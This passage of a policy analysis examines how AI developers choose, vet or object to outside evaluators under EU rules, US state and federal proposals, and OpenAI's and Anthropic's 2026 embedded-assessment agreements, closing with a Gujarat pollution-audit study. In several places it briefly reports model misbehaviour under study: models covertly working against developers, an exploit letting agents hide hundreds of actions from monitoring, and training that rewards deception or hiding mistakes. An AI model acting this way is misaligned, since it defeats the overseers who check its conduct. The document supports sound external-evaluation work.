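Experts must be competent, independent of AI providers, and able to work diligently and objectively. To assess independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a provider, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. So a candidate who advises one of the developer's rivals would raise a problem under the Regulation even if she had never worked for the developer. But the Commission only has to consider these ties, so a contract eight months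 old does not automatically exclude her.

The Commission's draft of March 2026 gave developers no formal way to object to an expert appointed to evaluate their models. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, criticised this omission in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It argued that a developer may know about ties to competitors or past litigation that the Commission has not discovered. Article 3(5) of the final text allows developers to submit "reasoned observations" about the appointed experts.

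A developer may object only on the ground that the expert does not meet the criteria for appointment. An expert's current consultancy with a rival developer fits that ground well. A past lawsuit between the expert and the developer fits less easily, and the developer would probably have to argue that it prevents her from being objective. Disagreement with her published views would not be enough.

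If the developer's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria, the Commission may end the appointment but does not have to. This standard is hard to meet because the best evidence of a tie to a rival is often a confidential contract that the developer cannot obtain. The provision also appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to observations submitted under paragraph 4, which concerns cybersecurity, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5.

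The procedure gives a developer more than a right to comment but less than a full right to object for cause. The Commission is independent of the developer, but it rules on complaints about its own choice of evaluator, and the Regulation provides no separate appeal on that point.

#### Observations after the appointment

Article 3(5) refers to experts who have already been appointed. The Regulation does not require the Commission to tell the developer their names in advance. It sets no deadline for the developer's observations or the Commission's reply, and it does not suspend access while the Commission considers those observations. The developer must still grant access within the time limit in the Commission's decision. An expert could therefore work with the model for days or weeks before the Commission finds that she still advises a rival.

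The developer may also be unable to monitor what an evaluator does during the evaluation, because the Commission may require it to disable logging where necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. CCIA Europe objected that logs are essential for security. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the power because a developer could otherwise watch the tests and adapt the model to them. Even so, logging is one of the safeguards that would answer a developer's objection to a particular evaluator, so a developer that cannot log the sessions has a stronger claim to be heard before that evaluator begins.

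The European Commission already has suitable procedures elsewhere in the same Regulation. If a developer facing a fine wants outside lawyers or technical experts to read the unredacted documents in the Commission's file, it must give the Commission their names in advance. If the Commission intends to disclose material that a company considers confidential, it must tell the company and allow one week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. The Commission could likewise name its own experts, wait a week and answer any observations before access starts. The developer would have more time to prepare for the evaluation, but it already learns of the evaluation from the request for access.

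Neither industry nor civil society got everything it asked for. CCIA Europe wanted to stop one expert from evaluating several competing developers and to keep the Commission from appointing members of the scientific panel, but the final text does neither. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the Commission to be required to remove any expert whose independence was compromised. The Regulation permits but does not require removal if a change of circumstances puts an expert's independence in serious doubt, or if an expert fails to protect confidential information. It did add a declaration of interest from every appointed expert, which Uuk had asked for.

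### Evaluators hired under the Code of Practice

A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice usually has to engage outside evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk. This commitment is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The developer picks the evaluator, so it can reject a candidate simply by not hiring them.

The appendix treats evaluators as adequately qualified if they have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. It requires evaluators to be independent but does not define independence. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers engage. The workshop did not cover experts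 whom the Commission appoints. Until the Office settles those standards, developers have considerable freedom to decide who counts as independent.

Under Appendix 3.5, a developer needs no outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the Code's risk assessment or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared. The second is when it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may still release the model, but it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

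The exception for a failed search could cover a developer that turned down a qualified evaluator. Suppose two organisations respond to a developer's call. One has poor security, and the other is well qualified but published a harsh report on the developer's last model. If the developer rejects both, it has literally failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The exception makes sense only if no qualified evaluator was available, but Appendix 3.5 does not expressly require the developer to accept the second organisation, and it gives that organisation no way to contest the refusal.

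The AI Office can question the developer's decision afterwards. Under Measure 7.4, the developer's report to the Office must explain its choice of evaluator by reference to the qualification criteria, or justify not having an evaluator. The measure does not require the developer to name rejected candidates or explain why it rejected them. To detect the exclusion of a harsh critic, the Office would therefore need to request the applications or hear from the critic.

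While the Code was still in draft, the think tank interface proposed somewhat stricter rules. Third-party assessment would be the default, developers would be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor, and the AI Office would accredit assessors. The final Code also mentions a four-week period (twenty business days), but as an example rather than a minimum. Accreditation would also have made it harder for a developer to claim that an accredited applicant was unqualified.

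Two further provisions in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code affect refusals. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter the parameters of an unreleased model. A failed check is a fair reason to keep an evaluator away from the weights, but it does not justify refusing her ordinary black-box access. The Code's measure on monitoring models after release also bars developers from legal or technical retaliation against evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not threatening public safety. Closing an evaluator's account because of a critical report would probably breach that rule, but it is less clear whether declining to hire her for the next model would.

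### American state laws

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit of large frontier developers. Each developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls.

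The developer's choice of auditor has some limits. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that payment may not depend on the audit's results. These restrictions are aimed mainly at auditors who might be too lenient. A developer worried about an auditor who works for a rival can simply hire someone else.

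An auditor with commercial ties like Accenture's to Anthropic might be permitted if "financial interest" covers only shareholdings, but might not be if it also covers joint commercial ventures.

Outsiders have few ways to challenge a developer's choice of auditor. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) states that the law creates no private right to sue, so an auditor whom a developer passes over cannot sue under it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general may enforce the civil penalties, which can reach $3 million per violation. If a developer hired an unqualified auditor or one with a conflict of interest, it would be up to the attorney general to act.

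Other states have started by approving evaluators. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws and bills on such bodies. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. This lets the public see who is in the business but does not assign an auditor to anyone.

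Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state may select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the verification as evidence in their favour in civil cases. A company that dislikes the available evaluators can stay out and lose only that benefit.

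### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 with bipartisan support, would go further than Illinois. According to Kalkar and colleagues, very large frontier developers would have to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, also provides for audits twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works on AI testing and standards, would issue the licences.

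The Great American draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a developer might have no claim for damages if an evaluator carelessly exposed its training methods. That would strengthen the argument for letting developers object to evaluators in advance, or for strict security checks before the government licenses an evaluator. The draft would override some state laws on AI governance, so states cannot assume that their own rules on choosing evaluators would still apply.

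Kalkar and colleagues compare who would license evaluators under each bill, but they record no procedure for objecting to a particular evaluator. A licensing system needs a separate rule for deciding which evaluator assesses which developer. If Congress leaves that choice to developers, they could pick from the licensed organisations without giving reasons. If Congress gives the choice to the Department of Commerce or CAISI, it would also have to decide what happens when a developer objects.

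The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also covers external auditors. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it cannot force developers to admit evaluators they do not want.

### A licensed list or an assigned evaluator

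A developer that chooses its evaluator from a licensed list can avoid a conflict of interest without disclosing it. For example, if it is secretly negotiating to buy a company that one evaluator owns, it can hire another. It can also choose specialists suited to its model, and no dispute over names delays the work. But it can also reject an evaluator for being strict without revealing the reason. If an authority assigns the evaluator, the developer can no longer choose. The authority then needs a way to learn about conflicts it has missed, and as CCIA Europe pointed out, the developer may be the only party that knows of them.

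The size of the list affects how much a developer gains from choosing. Suppose a state licenses five evaluators, the maximum in Connecticut's pilot, and the developer has a favourite. The developer is certain to get its favourite if it chooses freely, but has a 20% chance if an authority draws a name at random. If the developer can strike one name before the draw, the chance rises to 25%. If it can instead reject the first name drawn, the chance rises to 40%, because it can reject anyone but its favourite and get a second draw from the other four. With *n* evaluators and *k* rejections, the chance is 1/(*n* − *k*) if the developer strikes names before the draw and (*k* + 1)/*n* if it rejects them afterwards. An authority that grants peremptory objections should therefore require developers to use them before the draw.

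Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the list will probably be short at first. Kalkar and colleagues want the body that designates IVOs, or a trusted contractor, to check the security of each organisation and its personnel. These checks would settle many security objections at the licensing stage, so developers would not have to raise them again for every evaluation.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose an arbitration authority whose decisions are final and binding. In their design, an IVO plans what information it needs, and the oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. A company that objects must offer an alternative, and the arbitration authority decides if the two sides cannot agree. This approach is partly modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. Kalkar and colleagues designed the procedure for disputes over information, but a legislature could also let the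 authority decide objections to named evaluators. They would send technical disputes about findings to a separate panel of IVOs that took no part in the original evaluation. A developer that can contest mistaken findings before this panel has less reason to exclude an evaluator it expects to make mistakes.

A licensed list from which the developer chooses is probably adequate for a voluntary certificate, since the developer could decline the evaluation anyway. Assigning the evaluator is better when the result could lead to a fine or stop a release, because the developer then has the most to gain from a lenient one. The EU already divides the work roughly this way, with developers hiring evaluators under the Code and the Commission appointing its own for enforcement. The main weakness of the EU's approach is that the developer's observations may come too late to protect its secrets. A short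 notice period before access would largely fix this.

| Law or proposal | Who picks the evaluator? | May the developer object? | Grounds | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 (in force) | The Commission | Yes, by reasoned observations on appointed experts | The expert does not meet the legal criteria | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 (voluntary) | The developer | No procedure; it can decline to hire | No stated limits on refusal | The developer, which explains its final choice to the AI Office |
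| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | It can hire another qualified auditor | None needed | The developer; the attorney general enforces the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | The state designates IVOs and registers auditors; developers need not use an IVO | It can decline an IVO evaluation | None needed | The developer |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | The state selects up to five IVOs; companies volunteer | It can stay out of the pilot | None needed | The developer |
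| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Commerce licenses IVOs | Kalkar and colleagues record no procedure | None recorded | None recorded |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | CAISI licenses IVOs | Kalkar and colleagues record no procedure | None recorded | None recorded |

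## How OpenAI and Anthropic admitted evaluators in 2026

Almost no law assigns evaluators to developers, so contracts set most of the rules for admitting them. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026 and OpenAI on 16 November, after both companies' chief executives had promised evaluators employee-like access in September. Each company chose which organisations to admit. The agreements differ in what evaluators may see, which employees they may question and what they may publish. These terms can limit an evaluation as much as rejecting the evaluator would.

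### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights, and so far METR is the only organisation in it.

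Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Customer data and legally privileged material are off limits. So is model architecture, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share it, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

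The embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation gives Anthropic much of the protection it would get from excluding people with outside ties, because a METR employee who also works with OpenAI learns none of Anthropic's secrets as long as she stays outside the team. It protects Anthropic less when a team member later moves to a project at OpenAI, which METR also evaluates. A cooling-off period would cover that case and be milder than the proposed bar on serving two laboratories at once.

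Anthropic has no veto over METR's published findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted text.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights. As a first-tier evaluator, it cannot publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. METR reached the top tier after examining several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so in practice Anthropic gives established evaluators more freedom than new ones.

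There is a fair reason for this, since a company that has worked with an evaluator for a year knows whether its staff keep secrets. But a new evaluator has to submit its report for approval while it is hoping for promotion to a better tier, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic eventually promotes it for keeping secrets or for writing mild reports. Anthropic could remove some of that doubt by publishing its conditions for promotion, such as a clean security record over a set number of reviews.

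Accenture will red-team Anthropic's models and assess whether they behave as intended. It is an awkward choice under Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators, which are expertise (including the ability to recognise when a test has gone wrong), independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Clubic, independence rules out holding shares in the developer or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic pays Accenture, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Because Anthropic could stop paying, Accenture has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does.

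### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four pilot assessors: Apollo Research and METR, which had both worked with the company before; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, a lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The announcement includes protocols for agreeing on scope, working securely on site, settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing reports. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

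Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The table combines OpenAI's description of each assessment with the evaluators' own.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length or extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, code, datasets, training records with rewards and available reasoning, monitoring systems, authorised staff |
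| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest in reinforcement learning; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
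| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, in order to monitor and debug it | Findings to appear as the collaboration progresses | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The arrangement may well make training safer, but it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would admit a critic, since a developer has no obvious reason to keep out a lab that mainly helps its researchers.

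METR can set its own priorities within the training run and design its own searches and experiments. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and, Mother Jones reports, access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying such questions would have.

Apollo Research accepted terms from OpenAI that fell below its own published minimum. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the agreement, called for access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's terms limit Apollo to agreed claims, specific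 models and set periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it might be unfavourable.

That last promise is valuable but hard to enforce. Nearly everything about how a company trains its models is intellectual property, so a record may be both unfavourable and legitimately secret. Apollo cannot judge why OpenAI withheld a document that Apollo has never seen. A third party who could read the withheld material could better hold the company to its promise.

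#### Approval of individual team members

Mother Jones did not name the evaluators whose individual team members OpenAI approves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms the practice for one of the four. It says OpenAI must review and approve Transluce's embedded staff before the pilot, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. For the other three, the claim rests on the press report. Apollo's terms also include a list of approved people, but they are the OpenAI employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters.

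The grounds for objection in Transluce's clause are sensible and much the same as those in a rule on objections for cause, but here OpenAI judges its own objections. If OpenAI rejected a Transluce researcher because she once advised a rival, Transluce could raise the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives, and then with the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

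This committee is the closest thing to a neutral decider in any of the agreements. Transluce calls it independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so it would not meet the test of independence from both sides. It is also unclear whether the committee would hear a dispute about a rejected researcher, because the escalation clause covers "access, redactions, or other conditions", and the choice of staff may not count as one of those other conditions.

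Transluce has committed to reporting which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It could also publish at least the number of staff OpenAI rejected and the reason for each rejection. Readers of its final report would then know whether OpenAI had used its power to reject staff.

### Terms that can do the work of a veto

A developer can let in everyone an evaluator proposes and still prevent an unwelcome finding, or keep the public from learning of it.

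#### Scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and its monitors, that they had contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

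Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The two accounts may agree on the facts, since the largest reinforcement learning run in the company's history can involve a vast amount of material and still be only one part of one model's training.

Whether that is enough depends on the four claims Apollo has to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. At least the first three are claims that something did not happen. An evaluator with partial access can disprove such a claim but cannot establish it. Suppose one of a model's ten training stages rewarded deception. An evaluator who examines one stage chosen at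 random has a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and one who examines *k* of *n* stages has a *k*/*n* chance. If the developer picks the stage, the chance may be zero. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, reached a similar view in a memo on the pilot and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Such a report would be honest, but the public would learn little more from it than from a refusal of access. It might also do harm, since a hurried reader may take "no evidence of subversion" for a clean result. A contract can reduce that risk if it lists the evidence the evaluator would need to confirm each claim and the final report notes which evidence was missing. Apollo already has the right to describe questions it could not assess.

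#### Permitted interviewees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may discuss confidential matters with, although Apollo may suggest names. Formal conversations go on record. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside the approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, said in the same report that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

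Apollo cannot publish information from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. For example, if an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, report it on that evidence. If Apollo has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to her account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that it sought an attestation, did not get one, and therefore could not complete part of its work, but it may not publish what the engineer said.

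The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees get things wrong and their informal remarks should be checked before being published as findings. But OpenAI decides whether to attest, and it will find it easier to confirm a reassuring remark than a damaging one.

Employees also have reason to be careful. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Two of them linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, the company's ostensible reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The two accounts are compatible, since an employee who helps an evaluator shares information. The dispute is about whether the company had allowed it.

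Whoever was right, other employees now have to wonder how freely they can answer an evaluator's questions. A list of permitted interviewees has an advantage here, because the people on it know the company allows them to talk. Employees who are not on the list have to go through OpenAI, and they may know about problems nobody has asked about. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A rule protecting employees from dismissal for answering an admitted evaluator truthfully would help as much as a longer list.

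#### Consent to publication

The main dispute of the autumn was over publication. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that disputes and redactions arise because information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Another said Anthropic had become more open as the negotiations went on.

The talks started from the terms that METR had accepted from OpenAI in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had cut anything.

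By November OpenAI had accepted more openness. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the foundation's committee will get the complete findings.

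The restriction on internal models keeps findings about them from the public. If Transluce found that an evaluation missed deception in an unreleased model but worked well on released ones, it could publish only the good result. The committee would know about the failure, but readers would have to trust the committee to act on it.

Redactions also make the choice of evaluator more important. If Apollo concludes that a particular reward taught a model to hide its mistakes, and OpenAI redacts the details of that reward, readers cannot check the reasoning. They can only judge whether Apollo is competent and independent enough to be believed. A developer that removes much of the evidence and also picks the evaluator therefore leaves readers with less to check and less reason to trust the evaluator.

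#### Non-renewal

Almost all of these evaluators are waiting for the developer to make a further decision. SecureBio hopes Anthropic will give it more access. OpenAI and METR have not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. Transluce expects a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions, but the details are not settled. Each organisation will write its first report before it has signed another agreement.

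Pilots need room to change, so a company should not have to commit to years of access before anyone has tried the arrangement. It could still commit to giving written reasons for ending or shrinking a programme, and to letting the evaluator publish them. A decision not to renew would then leave at least some record.

### The developers' case

Developers can make a strong argument for control over admission, based mainly on trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may see source code, training data and reward systems on which the company has spent enormous sums. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators' staff taking such information to rivals. Even without stealing a file, a researcher who learns that one approach to training failed can save a competitor months of work by advising against it three months later. The developer knows best which of its secrets a rival would want,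 and so which of a candidate's past jobs are a problem.

Early publication of findings can also create a security risk. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing the details before OpenAI could fix the fault might have helped the agents or attackers that the monitoring is meant to catch. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the seven principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors. In one of them, OpenAI asks for time to fix findings before publication.

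OpenAI points out that embedded evaluation has no agreed standard. No public body licenses embedded evaluators or checks their staff, so if the developer did not vet them, perhaps nobody would. Developers new to this have reason to begin with short pilots and limited access. OpenAI says it will deepen its relationships with evaluators and share what it learns.

Participation is also voluntary. No law required either company to host evaluators for months, and a company that finds the conditions too risky can go back to offering ordinary accounts shortly before release. Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI's terms but welcomes the programme because the company chose credible partners without being forced to. ITPro sees more political pressure behind the decision, and OpenAI itself says that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. But that accord is unenforceable, so anyone writing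 rules without a statute behind them still needs the developer's consent and cannot demand terms that would make it withdraw.

These arguments justify careful screening of individuals, the use of company devices and a delay while engineers repair a fault. They give much less support for letting the developer control which questions an evaluator asks. They also do not show that the developer must make the final decision about a person, because an outside party could weigh the same evidence about a rival or a past leak. In the meantime, safeguards can provide much of the protection. Researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and company staff accompanied the researchers on site.

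### The critics' reply and the developers' answers

Critics mainly reply that OpenAI has not given evaluators the access it promised. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalls that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. Altman had already committed the company to employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job.

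Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects to the method as well as the amount. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over much of what evaluators examine, or set different terms for each of them. Different terms can be sensible when the questions differ, as they do here, but they make comparison hard. An evaluator negotiating alone also cannot easily insist on a right that the developer has granted to another.

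Three developments weaken the argument that no standard exists. AEF-1 already covers the operating conditions of evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. METR published its own proposals in October. Most importantly, Anthropic gave METR wider access and firmer publication rights a month before OpenAI announced its programme. Anthropic has similar secrets and the same competitors, so its example suggests that a developer can protect itself on more generous terms. This evidence is limited because the arrangement is only a few weeks old and has hardly had time to produce a leak or a harsh report.

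OpenAI answered some of this in a statement to NPR, carried by Boise State Public Radio. It said that evaluators may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to obtain statements from the company about things they learn informally. Replying to Meinke, Chen also said that Apollo can ask for more. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

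A right to ask has some value, especially when the evaluator can publish the refusals, but it leaves the decision with OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, considers the four projects reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step. The follow-up with Transluce and the second METR assessment will be an early test of whether it does.

### Where the agreements fall on the scale

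All of these agreements began with the developer freely choosing its evaluator, which is the "free selection" level on the scale from comment to refusal of all outsiders. The table also lists the developer's most important control over the evaluation after that choice.

| Agreement | Say over admission | Most important further control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Free selection | OpenAI decides what to withhold and which employees may discuss confidential matters |
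| OpenAI and METR | Free selection | The agreed scope covers one training run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Free selection, with an approval right over individual staff | Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Free selection | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic and METR | Free selection | Anthropic may require redactions in predefined categories, which METR may criticise publicly |
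| Anthropic and SecureBio | Free selection | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Free selection | Anthropic pays for the work |

Only the developer proposed organisations under these agreements, so neither company had to object to one. The events of 2026 therefore cannot be used to judge how often or how honestly developers would use a formal right of objection. Transluce's terms come closest to such a right, and a small change would turn them into one. OpenAI would keep its three grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but would have to state in writing which ground applied to the person and why, and somebody outside the company would decide on the objection.

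## How far the developer's choice can bias the findings

The 2026 agreements are too new to show whether evaluators a developer picks write milder reports than others would. Better evidence comes from fields where someone has checked auditors' findings against an independent measurement. The best evidence is on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed a firm to lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

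Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. A control group of 240 plants carried on as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

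- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
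- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but in the backchecks, 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, though they still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

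About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, though the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

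Nobody can say how much of this came from taking away the plant's choice of auditor, because the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately and applied them as a package. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the first-year results still combine the effects of the other three changes. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Backchecks are a weak incentive if plants can keep rehiring lenient auditors, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking samples.

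Audit firms that worked in both groups at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms, compared with 15 points across all firms. A similar comparison using the backchecks gave a less certain estimate. These results suggest that auditors wrote mild reports because of the terms they worked under, and that plants did not need to find unusually lenient firms. A developer that controls an evaluator's pay and renewal may therefore get a milder report even if it has little say over who writes it.

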